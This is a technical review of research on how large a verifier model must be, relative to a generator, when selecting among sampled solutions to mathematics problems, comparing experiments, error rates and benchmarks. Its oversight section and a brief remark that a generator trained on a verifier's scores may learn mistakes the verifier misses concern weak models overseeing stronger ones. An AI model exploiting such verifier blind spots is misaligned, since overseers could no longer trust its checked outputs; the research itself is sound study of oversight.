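# How large a verifier must be, relative to the generator, in best-of-n mathematical reasoning

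## Best-of-n selection and what verifier size means

Best-of-n selection is a way to get more accurate answers from a language model without training it further. One model, the generator, writes n separate solutions to the same problem. A second model or program, the verifier, scores each solution without seeing the reference answer, and the system returns the highest-scoring solution. The method is common in mathematics and programming, where researchers can check the returned answers afterwards and measure how often the verifier picked a correct one.

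*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) established the approach that later work in mathematics followed. Using models from the GPT-3 family, the OpenAI team sampled 100 solutions to each test problem and returned the one that a trained verifier ranked highest. This improved accuracy about as much as a 30-fold increase in the size of the generator. If adding a verifier can substitute for using a much larger generator, it matters a good deal how large the verifier has to be.

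### A worked example

One of the sample problems in that paper concerns a dairy farmer. Mrs. Lim collected 68 gallons of milk yesterday morning and 82 yesterday evening. This morning's milking gave 18 gallons fewer than yesterday morning's. She sold some of the milk in the afternoon and has 24 gallons left. At $3.50 a gallon, how much did she earn? Suppose a generator writes these four solutions:

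| Candidate | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 68 − 18 = 50 this morning; 68 + 82 + 50 = 200 in all; 200 − 24 = 176 sold | $616 |
| B | 82 − 18 = 64 this morning; 68 + 82 + 64 = 214 in all; 214 − 24 = 190 sold | $665 |
| C | The same steps as B in different words | $665 |
| D | 68 − 18 = 50 this morning; 68 + 82 + 50 = 200 in all, all of it sold | $700 |

Candidate A is right, and Candidate B differs from it only in subtracting the 18 gallons from the evening figure. This makes B wrong but still plausible, since every calculation in it is correct. A verifier that only checks the arithmetic would score A and B equally. To prefer A, it must also work out from the question what "fewer" refers to. Much of the disagreement about verifier size seems to be about how many real errors resemble B's and how many are simple arithmetic slips.

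### The ceiling and the free baseline

Pass@n, or coverage, is the share of problems for which at least one of n candidates is correct, so no selection rule can achieve higher accuracy than pass@n. The milk problem counts towards pass@4 because candidate A is correct, whichever candidate the verifier chooses.

If the generator solves a given problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This formula applies to a single problem, and using an average accuracy across problems gives misleading results. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, on 128 problems from the MATH competition dataset. The model's average solve rate is 27% per attempt. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give a 96% chance of at least one success. The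 measured solve rates give an average chance of only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

Majority voting returns the most common final answer among the candidates. It needs only the samples, so it is the baseline for judging a verifier. On the milk problem it returns $665, because B and C outvote A. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, Iyengar reports that majority voting levels off near 43% while coverage (pass@n) reaches 98%. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) call the difference between pass@n and the accuracy achieved the generation-verification gap, which is about 55 points here.

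A verifier helps most when correct answers are in the minority. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports a test on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Among puzzles with both correct and incorrect candidates in 32 samples, a trained verifier selected a wrong answer 3.1% of the time, compared with 24.7% for majority voting.

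Beating the vote doesn't quite prove that a verifier is good at checking, though. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about video, points out that a verifier may win simply because it answers the question better than the generator does. In its test of five verifiers on one fixed pool of candidates, the weakest gained the most from seeing the candidates. The same confusion can arise in mathematics. A large verifier that improves a small generator's results might have done as well by solving the problems alone, in which case its success would be little evidence of how large a verifier must be to check answers.

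### Kinds of verifier

An outcome reward model reads a whole solution and predicts whether its final answer is correct. Its training labels are easy to produce. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and marked each one by its final answer alone. This marks some solutions as correct even though they reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and the reference answer is occasionally wrong. They estimate that under 2% of their problems contain serious errors, but one of the three samples they printed has one. In it, six people at a party share 36 sodas. Three of them drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, which makes 22 and leaves 14. The printed solution adds another 3 to the total for no stated reason and arrives at 11.

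A process reward model scores each step of a solution. On candidate B it should give a low score to 82 − 18 and so locate the mistake, but it usually needs labels for individual steps, which cost more to collect. The verifier that Cobbe and colleagues preferred falls between these designs. It made a prediction after every token (a word or part of a word), although its only training signal was the final answer. It ended up more accurate than a version that gave one score at the end.

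Generative verifiers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied generative verifiers that were general-purpose models with no special training for the task. Such a model is also called a prompted judge when it works only from an instruction to assess a solution. Prompted judges tend to give coarse scores, sometimes only 0 or 1, while reward models give a continuous number. Coarse scores produce ties, so the system needs another rule for choosing among the tied candidates.

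Lean, a program that mechanically checks each step of a formal proof, is a near-perfect verifier. However, it can only check proofs written in its own language.

### Two error rates

A verifier that accepts or rejects solutions can fail in two ways. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions that it accepts, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect solutions that it rejects. Let p be the generator's accuracy. The chance that a random candidate is correct and passes the verifier is p·TPR. The chance that it is incorrect and passes anyway is (1 − p)(1 − TNR). The share of correct solutions among those the verifier accepts is therefore

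p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR)).

Suppose there are 100 candidates, with p = 0.30, TPR = 0.90 and TNR = 0.60. The verifier accepts 27 of the 30 correct candidates and 28 of the 70 incorrect ones, so 27/55, or about 0.49, of the accepted candidates are correct. This is 19 points above the generator's accuracy, a difference that Zhou and colleagues call the verification gain, but an accepted solution is still slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

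Improving the TNR helps more here than improving the TPR. A perfect TPR would lift the share only to 0.52, while a TNR of 0.80 would lift it to 0.66. The share also depends heavily on p. On a problem that the generator solves 5% of the time, only about 11% of the solutions the original verifier accepts are correct. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same tendency in practice. When human experts re-marked solutions that a verifier had passed, they found a higher share of false passes on problems that had taken more attempts to produce any passing solution.

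Drawing more samples does not remove the problem. Iyengar considers a system that picks at random among the accepted candidates, assuming independent candidates and fixed error rates. Its chance of returning a correct answer is the share above multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate. In the worked case, this product reaches 0.49 by ten samples and stays there as more are drawn, while pass@10 is 0.97.

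Best-of-n selection takes the highest-scoring candidate instead of a random accepted one. As n grows, its accuracy approaches the share of correct solutions among those with the highest scores. This share may be higher or lower than 0.49, depending on which wrong solutions the verifier scores highest. If enough wrong solutions score near the top, drawing more samples can lower accuracy, an effect called over-optimisation.

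### Four meanings of size

The simplest measure of a verifier's size is its number of parameters, or adjustable weights. The size ratio is the verifier's parameter count divided by the generator's. Cobbe and colleagues worked mainly with models of 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and by default they used a verifier the same size as the generator, a ratio of 1.

A verifier's size can also mean its ability to solve the problems itself. Zhou and colleagues measured this ability by sampling 64 solutions per problem from each verifier and recording the share that were correct. Parameter count is at best a rough guide to this ability. A recent small model may well solve more problems than an older model several times its size, in which case it would be odd to call the small model the weaker verifier.

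Verifier size can also mean the compute used for each judgment. A common approximation is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens the model writes. By that measure, a 7-billion-parameter verifier that writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning uses ten times as much compute as a 70-billion-parameter judge that writes 40, even though the smaller model needs less memory.

The last sense of verifier size is the amount of training data, which can partly make up for fewer parameters. In the experiments of Cobbe and colleagues, verifiers did not help when the training set was small, and the 175-billion-parameter verifiers needed fewer training problems than the 6-billion-parameter ones to outperform a generator working alone. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) built a set of almost 6,000 research-level questions and trained a 2-billion-parameter model on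 a 35-billion-parameter model's responses. The small model gained 2.8 points at finding answers and 10.6 points at classifying mathematical claims as true or false. Classifying a claim is not the same as checking a worked solution, but the result suggests that training can improve judgment considerably more than solving.

A verifier may be small in one of these senses and large in another. For example, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter verifier on scores from a collection of much larger models.

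### Two opposed intuitions

One intuition is that checking is easier than solving, so a small verifier should be enough. Cobbe and colleagues gave the relative ease of checking as a reason for training verifiers. Factoring is the standard example. Finding the prime factors of a very large number may be infeasible, but anyone who has the factors can multiply them to confirm the result.

The opposite intuition is that a verifier must understand a solution to judge it, and so must be about as capable as the generator. Spotting the misreading in candidate B takes much of the understanding needed to solve the milk problem. Zhou and colleagues note that developers often use the strongest available models as verifiers, assuming that models that can solve a problem can also judge its solutions well. Several earlier studies had found that the abilities to solve and to judge are correlated.

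The factoring example probably overstates the case for small verifiers. A verifier can check a pair of factors by multiplying them, but to check the answer $616 it has to follow the working or redo it. Following an argument is still usually easier than finding one, especially when the difficulty lies in a single clever idea, so the checker should keep some advantage, though how much is an empirical question.

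Small verifiers may also succeed by relying on fairly coarse heuristics instead of checking solutions thoroughly, as Cobbe and colleagues suspected theirs often did. Such a verifier could work well on one generator's solutions and badly on another's if the second generator's mistakes lacked the usual surface signs.

### What the answer means for oversight

Developers use models to check the output of other models because human review is slow and expensive. If judging a solution takes about as many tokens as writing it, a verifier the same size as the generator roughly doubles the compute needed per sample, while one a twentieth of the size adds about 5%. This difference may determine whether an operator checks every output or only a few. At present, verification often takes a lot of compute. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that beating majority voting can take 10 to 128 times the compute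 per query.

Verifier size matters for oversight as well as cost. If a verifier must be as capable as its generator, only a model of equal strength can check the most capable model, and that may be a copy that misses the same errors. If much weaker verifiers suffice, people could oversee a powerful system with a model that they understand better and have more reason to trust. Best-of-n mathematics is convenient for studying this because the correct answers are known, but success there would not guarantee success on tasks where nobody can check the answers.

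### The benchmarks

The experiments repeatedly use four sets of problems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the leading models score close to its ceiling and their scores no longer reliably separate them. Most of the four sets are saturated by this definition.

- GSM8K tests grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic; *MathArena* (2025) already described it as largely saturated in May 2025.
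- MATH500 is a sample of 500 competition problems, from prealgebra to precalculus; Akhtar and colleagues list five models from 2025 that score between 98.2% and 99.2%, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that newer models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report a score.
- AIME is a selective American school competition with 30 problems a year, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer; the top score on the leaderboard Vals AI's *AIME* (2026) stood at 98.13% when the company retired the test.
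- OlympiadBench contains 8,476 olympiad-level problems across several sciences, from which *When2Think* (2026) takes 674 English-language mathematics problems; it probably leaves the best models little room, given that they reach 94% on Apex Shortlist, a set of 48 difficult competition problems that Dekoninck and colleagues compiled from 2025 contests.

When a generator solves 98% of the problems in a benchmark, choosing among its answers can barely improve accuracy. Dekoninck and colleagues consider such benchmarks still useful for evaluating smaller models and measuring the effect of new methods, and research on verifier size uses them for these purposes. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, used open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as generators. Such findings apply most directly to generators that still fail often on school and competition mathematics.

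## Experiments that vary generator and verifier size separately

If a large generator with a large verifier outperforms a small pair, that doesn't show which of the two models had to be large. To find out, researchers have to build both models in several sizes and test mixed pairs too. Three studies from 2021 and 2023 did this for school mathematics, and their conclusions appear to conflict. In one, the generator's size mattered more; in another, the verifier's size did; and in the third, a small verifier judging a large generator's solutions did worse than majority voting. These studies remain the main evidence on mixed pairs because later ones have mostly varied one size at a time, though current models are far more accurate than any of those tested.

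### Three early experiments

In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues varied the sizes of their GPT-3 generators and verifiers independently on GSM8K, with 100 candidates per problem. A large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier. Verification still helped a great deal when the verifier was much smaller than the generator, which led them to suspect that their verifiers were using coarse heuristics.

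Two years later, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *TinyGSM* with much smaller models. Their generators had 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters and wrote each solution as a short Python program, which an interpreter ran. They trained the generators on 12.3 million synthetic problems written by GPT-3.5. They trained the verifiers on 48 sampled solutions to each of the 7,473 training questions in GSM8K, with each solution labelled only by whether its final answer was correct. At test time the verifier chose one of 48 candidates. The table gives the accuracy of every generator-verifier pair, in percent, on GSM8K and on SVAMP, a set of 1,000 simpler word problems with variations that often confuse language models.

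| Verifier | GSM8K, 125M generator | GSM8K, 350M generator | GSM8K, 1.3B generator | SVAMP, 125M generator | SVAMP, 350M generator | SVAMP, 1.3B generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | 65.9 | 68.2 | – | – | – |
| 125M | 68.9 | 68.8 | 71.7 | 63.2 | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| 350M | 67.3 | 71.3 | 78.3 | 64.6 | 68.7 | 72.3 |
| 1.3B | 76.1 | 79.2 | 81.5 | 74.1 | 79.0 | 75.6 |

The two pairs with the largest size difference have the same total number of parameters. On GSM8K, the 125M generator with the 1.3B verifier reached 76.1%, while the 1.3B generator with the 125M verifier reached 71.7%. Increasing the verifier from 125M to 1.3B added an average of 9.1 points across the three generators, and the same increase in the generator added 6.4 points across the three verifiers. Liu and colleagues said this contradicted their intuition that checking is easier than generating.

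The pattern has exceptions. With the 350M verifier, using a larger generator raised accuracy by 11.0 points, more than any increase in verifier size did. For the smallest generator, moving from the 125M to the 350M verifier lowered accuracy slightly. Each figure has a standard error of a little over one point, so some of these exceptions are probably noise.

Subtracting the top row from the others gives the verification gain for each pair. The 1.3B verifier added 13.0 points to the smallest generator, 13.3 to the middle one and 13.3 to the largest, although it was about 10, 4 and 1 times their respective sizes. Equal-sized pairs gained anywhere from 5.4 to 13.3 points. In this experiment, the verifier's size predicts the gain much better than its size relative to the generator.

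The 125M generator with the 1.3B verifier beat the 1.3B generator working alone by 7.9 points, which suggests that a large verifier succeeds not only because it could have solved the problems itself. However, the verifier had the advantage of training on real GSM8K questions, which the generators never saw. Zhou and colleagues found no such gain with ready-made models. On 181 mathematics problems, GPT-4o was as accurate when it judged the solutions of a 4-billion-parameter model as when it solved the problems itself.

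On SVAMP, the large verifier still improved the two smaller generators by 9 to 11 points, but improved the 1.3B generator by only 3.4. The 350M generator with the 1.3B verifier beat every other pair, including the largest. The lopsided pairs were 1.9 points apart, which could easily be chance. The verifiers were not trained on SVAMP, and the pattern may be weaker there because they had learned features specific to GSM8K solutions.

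Liu and colleagues found some direct evidence of such habits when they displayed a verifier's score after each token of three solutions to one problem. The problem asked how far a car can go on a 12-gallon tank if it used 4 gallons to travel 100 miles. The verifier's final verdict was right each time, and its intermediate scores made sense for two of the solutions. They were strange for the third, which was correct but roundabout. It multiplied the remaining 8 gallons by 25 miles per gallon and then added the 100 miles already driven. The researchers inferred that the verifier relied on patterns in the generator's output that might not hold elsewhere, much as Cobbe and colleagues had suspected.

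In *MATH-SHEPHERD*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested every pairing of LLaMA2 generators and verifiers with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. The verifiers were process reward models trained on automatically labelled steps. A helper model wrote eight continuations from each step, and the step counted as good if at least one reached the correct answer. Each solution received the score of its lowest-scoring step.

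Wang and colleagues found that a 70B verifier significantly improved a 7B generator's results, while a 7B verifier choosing among a 70B generator's solutions did worse than majority voting. They concluded that the verifier should be more powerful than the generator.

### Why the results disagree

Suppose a developer can afford one large model and one small one. Let a_L and a_S be the accuracies of the large and small generators alone, and let g(V, G) be the verification gain when verifier V judges generator G's solutions. Using the large model as the generator is better when

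a_L − a_S > g(V_L, G_S) − g(V_S, G_L).

A large generator with a small verifier outperforms the reverse pairing only if the large generator's lead before verification exceeds the extra gain from the large verifier. For the largest and smallest sizes in TinyGSM, that lead was 5.1 points. The large verifier added 13.0 points to the small generator and the small verifier added 3.5 to the large one, a difference of 9.5. The small generator with the large verifier therefore scored 4.4 points higher.

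The large generator's lead before verification was much bigger in the GPT-3 experiment. Cobbe and colleagues reported 20.6% for a fine-tuned 6B model and estimated, by extending a trend line, that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to reach 80%. A straight line between those points on a logarithmic scale puts a 175B model about 14 points above the 6B one. If TinyGSM's generators had been 14 points apart, with the same verification gains, the large generator would have finished about 4.5 points ahead, so the gap between generators is enough on its own to reverse the result.

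TinyGSM contains a small reversal of this kind. When one model has 125M parameters and the other 350M, accuracy is 68.8% with the larger model as the generator and 67.3% with it as the verifier. The difference is within the noise, but it suggests that the rule "scale the verifier first" may not hold even within one family of models.

The gap was probably small in TinyGSM because of the training data. The generators trained on 12.3 million problems, which seems to have compensated for much of the smaller generators' lack of parameters, while the verifiers trained on only 7,473 questions. In the earlier GPT-3 experiment, generators and verifiers trained on the same 7,500 or so problems. If extra parameters are most useful where data is scarce, they would help the verifier most in TinyGSM and could help both models in the GPT-3 experiment. This explanation is plausible, but testing it properly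 would require verifiers trained on as much data as the generators.

The choice of baseline explains much of the remaining conflict. Cobbe and colleagues compared verification with a single answer from a fine-tuned generator, and Wang and colleagues compared it with majority voting. Wang and colleagues' generator reached 88.0% on GSM8K by voting over 256 samples. Liu and colleagues list a single-answer accuracy of 82.3% for a 70B LLaMA2 model fine-tuned on the same data. A verifier that brought such a model to 86% would do better than a single answer but worse than voting. The 125M verifier in TinyGSM added 3.5 points to the 1.3B generator's accuracy, less than the roughly 6 points that voting added in the LLaMA2 experiment. But voting reportedly helped little in TinyGSM, so the small verifier had a weaker baseline to beat.

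The two studies also had different research questions. The LLaMA2 7B and 70B generators scored 66.6% and 82.3% on GSM8K, so the 70B generator with a poor verifier may well have remained more accurate than the 7B generator with a good one, the same ordering that Cobbe and colleagues found. That ordering is useful for deciding whether to put parameters into the generator or the verifier. The comparison with voting is more useful to someone who already has a strong generator and wants to know whether a small verifier adds anything.

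Another difference is that Wang and colleagues drew the verifiers' training solutions from 7B and 13B models, so the 70B generator's solutions were unfamiliar to every verifier. This may have hurt the 7B verifier, but it can't have been decisive by itself, because the 70B verifier trained on the same solutions and still beat voting by 5.2 points on GSM8K with the 70B generator. A larger verifier may generalise better to unfamiliar solutions.

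In TinyGSM, accuracy barely fell when the verifier scored solutions from a generator it had not been trained on. With the 1.3B generator, a 350M verifier trained on a 350M generator's solutions reached 78.1%, compared with 78.3% for a 350M verifier trained on the 1.3B generator's solutions. However, both generators had learned from the same synthetic programs, so they probably made similar mistakes.

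*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) reports a better result with a small verifier. Training an 8B verifier on 480,000 judgments of a 70B model's own solutions to MATH problems made it much more accurate than the untrained 8B model and improved the final answers. The size ratio was about the same as in the pair that failed for Wang and colleagues. But this system used the verifier's scores to weight votes instead of returning the highest-scoring solution, so the source of the training solutions may not fully explain the difference from Wang and colleagues' result.

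Step labels seem to explain very little of the difference between the studies. They should have given the small verifier in the LLaMA2 experiment an advantage over the outcome-trained verifiers in the other two studies, yet it had the worst result. Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of label directly on GSM8K with the 70B generator, and step labels gave 93.2% and outcome labels 91.8%. That difference is large enough to matter to a developer but too small to reverse the comparison between sizes.

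### Parameter count and ability

Some other results in MATH-SHEPHERD suggest that the generator's ability matters more than its parameter count. Besides testing combinations of generator and verifier sizes, Wang and colleagues applied a single verifier to three generators on each benchmark. One of the generators was LLemma-34B, a model specialised in mathematics. The table compares their process reward model with majority voting, using 256 candidates.

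| Benchmark and verifier | Generator | Size ratio | Voting (%) | Verifier (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 70B | LLemma-34B | 2.1 | 82.6 | 90.9 | +8.3 |
| GSM8K, 70B | LLaMA2-70B | 1.0 | 88.0 | 93.2 | +5.2 |
| GSM8K, 70B | DeepSeek-67B | 1.0 | 88.2 | 93.3 | +5.1 |
| MATH500, 34B | LLaMA2-70B | 0.5 | 39.4 | 44.5 | +5.1 |
| MATH500, 34B | LLemma-34B | 1.0 | 44.2 | 46.0 | +1.8 |
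| MATH500, 34B | DeepSeek-67B | 0.5 | 45.4 | 47.0 | +1.6 |

On both benchmarks, the verifier's advantage shrinks as the generator gets better at the problems. The advantage shows no such pattern with the size ratio, and on MATH500 its largest and smallest values both occur at a ratio of 0.5. The 34B verifier helped LLaMA2-70B most, which was the weakest of the three generators on that benchmark despite having the most parameters. A verifier half the generator's size was therefore enough when it came from a model with better mathematical training. Three generators per benchmark is a small sample, and on GSM8K the stronger generators also left less room for improvement.

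In another experiment, Wang and colleagues kept both models at 7 billion parameters and improved only the generator. They trained the generator, Mistral-7B, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores, and used the verifier to supply the scores. Before this training, the verifier beat majority voting by 3.2 points on GSM8K and 2.2 on MATH500. Afterwards, it was 1.0 point ahead on GSM8K and 1.2 points behind on MATH500.

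The researchers attributed this to the verifier no longer being good enough for the stronger generator. The generator may also have learned to make mistakes that this kind of verifier tends to miss, since it had trained on such a verifier's scores. The verifier's scores were still somewhat useful, as combining them with the vote gave 43.5% on MATH500, compared with 42.3% for the vote alone.

### Verifier size against training data

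Yue and Qu (2026) made the most direct recent comparison of verifier size with training data in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*. They gave a fine-tuned 7B generator the text and formal premises of each problem and asked for a numerical answer, such as a length or an angle. The generator wrote 16 solutions to each of 184 hard problems. The system then chose an answer by weighted voting, adding up the verifier's scores for each distinct answer and returning the one with the highest total.

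The trained verifiers learned from solutions labeled only for their final answer. The full training set had 31,701 solutions. Pass@16 was 79.4%. The methods reached the following accuracies.

| Verifier | Verifier's training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (majority voting) | – | 42.9 |
| 7B | Easy and medium problems | 46.2 |
| 7B | Easy, medium and hard problems | 53.4 |
| 32B | None | 47.3 |
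| 32B | Easy, medium and hard problems | 57.6 |

With the full training set, the larger verifier was 4.2 points better, or about eight problems. Yue and Qu call this result modest. They completed only two of the three planned runs with the 32B model, and the individual comparisons between training runs were not statistically significant. The 7B verifier also came from Qwen2.5 and the 32B verifier from the newer Qwen3, both families of open models from Alibaba, so some of the difference may come from a better base model rather than a larger one.

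Yue and Qu estimate that in-domain data, meaning training solutions to problems of the same kind, added 10 to 11 points at either verifier size. This fits the 32B verifier, which gained 10.3 points from training. For the 7B verifier, however, the 10.5-point figure is its advantage over majority voting, so it includes everything the verifier contributed. A 7B verifier that had already trained on easier problems gained 7.2 points from adding hard ones.

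On each of these measures, the training data helped more than increasing the verifier from 7B to 32B. The fully trained 7B verifier also beat the untrained 32B one by about 6 points.

It's less clear that the verifiers had learned to check geometry. On a different set of hard problems, Yue and Qu used GPT-5.4 to examine the derivations behind 195 correct answers. It judged 12 derivations to be supported by the premises and rejected 181, most often because the solution relied on a made-up geometric relation or applied a theorem without establishing its conditions. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 of the verdicts they checked. These were selected solutions, so the proportions may not hold for all of the generator's solutions. Even so, a verifier that accepted only sound derivations would have had few solutions to choose from. The trained verifiers must have gotten much of their advantage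 from other signs that an answer was right.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested verifiers on 64 candidates per problem from a 7B generator. On MATH500, the team's own 7B and 72B process reward models both reached 87.8%, so a tenfold increase in size made no difference. Two 7B verifiers trained on older datasets, one of them from Wang and colleagues, reached 84.2% and 83.6%, so better data added about 4 points on this benchmark.

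Across all six benchmarks, however, the 72B verifier led the 7B verifier by an average of 3.1 points, while the better data added only about 1 point. It led by 3.9 points on OlympiadBench and 4.8 on Minerva Math, two benchmarks where the generator did much worse than on MATH500. Verifier size may matter more on harder problems, although the 72B verifier had only a small lead on some of the other benchmarks.

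The quality and variety of the training data matter, as well as its quantity. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, trained process reward models on 400,000 examples from each of three sources. The best results came from a filtered set that kept only steps where several models agreed on the error's location.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways to enlarge a verifier's training set. For the same number of examples, adding new questions helped more than adding more solutions to existing ones. The gap was wider with 64 candidates than with 4. On this evidence, a developer with a fixed budget should probably collect more varied questions before sampling more solutions to existing ones.

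### Later experiments with one size fixed

Several later studies kept the generator fixed and increased the verifier's size. Chen and colleagues trained process reward models in seven sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and applied them to the same generator. Accuracy rose with verifier size, quickly at first and then more slowly. Hou and colleagues found that 32B verifiers did better than 9B ones on MATH500 and GSM8K. This held for both a 9B generator from the GLM family, whose models had supplied the verifiers' training solutions, and Llama3-8B, whose solutions were not in the training data. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that a 72B reward model picked better solutions than a 7B one from those a 1.5B generator produced in 14 languages.

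Across these experiments, a larger verifier usually helped, but with diminishing returns. The results don't establish a minimum size, because even the smaller verifiers were often about as large as the generator. In the multilingual test, the smaller verifier was nearly five times the generator's size.

Studies that fix the verifier and enlarge the generator are more relevant to oversight, where the supervised system may keep improving. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) applied one trained verifier to generators of 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Choosing the highest-scoring solution was slightly worse than majority voting with few candidates and far worse with many. Methods that combined the verifier's scores with the vote beat majority voting alone at every generator size. A fixed verifier can therefore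 remain useful as the generator grows, provided that its scores are combined with the vote.

Yue and Qu found little benefit from a larger generator when the verifier was fixed. On 441 hard geometry problems, replacing the 7B generator with a 14B one raised pass@16 by 2.8 points, but raised the accuracy of the chosen answers by only 0.6 points (uncertainty interval −1.4 to 2.5). The larger generator produced correct answers to more problems, but the 7B verifier mostly failed to select them.

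They also tested whether a verifier works better on solutions from its own base model, using three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The advantage was 1.1 points, with an interval that included zero. The choice of generator made far more difference. Pass@16 ranged from 43% to 80% across the three models, even though they were almost the same size.

A fixed verifier can fall behind partly because stronger generators make more convincing mistakes. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), GPT-4o-mini judged GSM8K answers from generators of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It accepted a larger share of the wrong answers as the generators grew, so its true negative rate fell. The increase levelled off among the three largest generators. The 32B generator made only 67 mistakes, so the estimate for that size is imprecise.

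### Size crossings in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning studies provide further size comparisons, but they use the verifier's scores to train the generator, called the policy, and usually test it on one answer per problem, without selection. Hou and colleagues used a fixed 32B reward model to train policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters. The average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4 points for the smallest policy to 1.9 for the largest. They suggest that errors in the reward model may be responsible. Larger policies also score higher before training, which could account for part of the decline.

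The same study shows why these results may not carry over to best-of-n selection. Better reward models improved both selection and training, but they improved training considerably less. With four samples per prompt, a 9B policy rose from 48.2% to 51.4% on MATH when trained with a 9B reward model, and to 53.5% with a 32B reward model. With 16 samples per prompt, the policies trained with the two reward models scored only half a point apart.

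*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports a clearer failure when the verifier and generator are the same size. A 1.7B policy had limited success learning to judge its own responses, and the resulting reward model did not improve the policy. The main experiments used a 32B reward model with the same policy. In a separate comparison of three 32B reward models, the one trained on the policy's own responses gave better results than the two trained on other models' responses. This is stronger evidence for matching the verifier's training data to the generator than TinyGSM's 0.2-point difference, though it comes from training the policy rather than selecting among its responses.

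Outside mathematics, *LongR* (2026) tested two policies with each of three verifiers on tasks that require reasoning over long documents. The 8B policy's average score was 34.6 with a 1.7B verifier, 36.2 with a 4B verifier and 36.8 with a 32B verifier. The 4B policy scored 35.1, 35.4 and 36.1 with the same verifiers. The 8B policy got most of its gain from the step to the 4B verifier, which is half its size, while the 4B policy gained more from the step to 32B.

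*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that training time also matters. Under a fixed judge that reasoned before scoring, an 8B policy reached a higher peak than smaller policies but began to decline after about 130 training steps. A 4B policy peaked at around step 320, and the two smallest kept improving until near the end of the recorded run. A judge that looks adequate for a large policy early in training may not be adequate later. However, the task was to satisfy general preferences rather than solve mathematics problems, and another model measured quality.

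## Surveys of ready-made models judging one another

Training verifiers at several sizes takes a lot of compute, so experiments that do it usually cover only a few pairs of models. Surveys avoid this training by prompting existing models to judge one another's solutions. Three surveys from 2025 together cover hundreds of pairs, enough to show which errors verifiers miss and when. Size is much less controlled in these surveys, because two existing models rarely differ in size alone.

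### Reranking ten solutions

In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced JETTS, a benchmark that measures how well judges choose among a generator's responses. The ten judges they tested were language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that their developers had fine-tuned to evaluate other models' responses. The eight generators had 6.7 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks covered mathematics, programming and following instructions. The mathematics problems came from GSM8K, from the hardest level of MATH, and from CHAMP, a set of 270 competition problems.

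The generator wrote ten responses to each problem, one by greedy decoding (taking the most probable token at every step) and nine by random sampling. Most of the judges could only compare two responses at a time, so the researchers ran a round-robin tournament. Ten responses make 45 pairs, and the judge compared each pair in both orders because the order often affects its choice, so choosing one answer took 90 judgments. A response earned one point for winning both times and half a point if the two verdicts conflicted.

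The generators started from very different accuracies, which makes raw improvements hard to compare. The JETTS researchers used a measure they call normalized helpfulness:

h = (p_judge − p_greedy) / (p_oracle − p_greedy).

Here p_judge is the accuracy of the responses the judge chose, p_greedy is the accuracy of the greedy responses, and p_oracle is pass@10, the accuracy of a judge that always finds a correct response when there is one. Such a judge scores 1, and always returning the greedy response scores 0. A negative score therefore means that nine extra samples and 90 judgments made the result worse.

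The table gives the formula's results for Llama-3.1-8B's solutions to GSM8K problems. SFR-Judge and Skywork-Critic are families of judges, each with an 8B and a 70B version.

| How the system chose | Size ratio | Accuracy (%) | Normalized helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | – | 82.1 | −0.33 |
| Greedy response | – | 85.7 | 0 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 1 | 88.9 | 0.30 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 1 | 89.1 | 0.32 |
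| Majority voting | – | 90.8 | 0.48 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 9 | 91.4 | 0.53 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 9 | 93.7 | 0.75 |
| Perfect judge | – | 96.4 | 1 |

Random choice has a helpfulness well below zero because sampled responses are less accurate than greedy ones. A judge with negative helpfulness can therefore still be much better than chance.

In mathematics, helpfulness rose with the logarithm of the size ratio across all the judge-generator pairs, and the linear trend was statistically significant. Near a ratio of 0.1, as when an 8B judge chooses among a 70B model's solutions, helpfulness was negative on average. Instruction following was easier to judge, and the judges helped at every ratio. In programming, they did harm on average, and a larger ratio made no difference.

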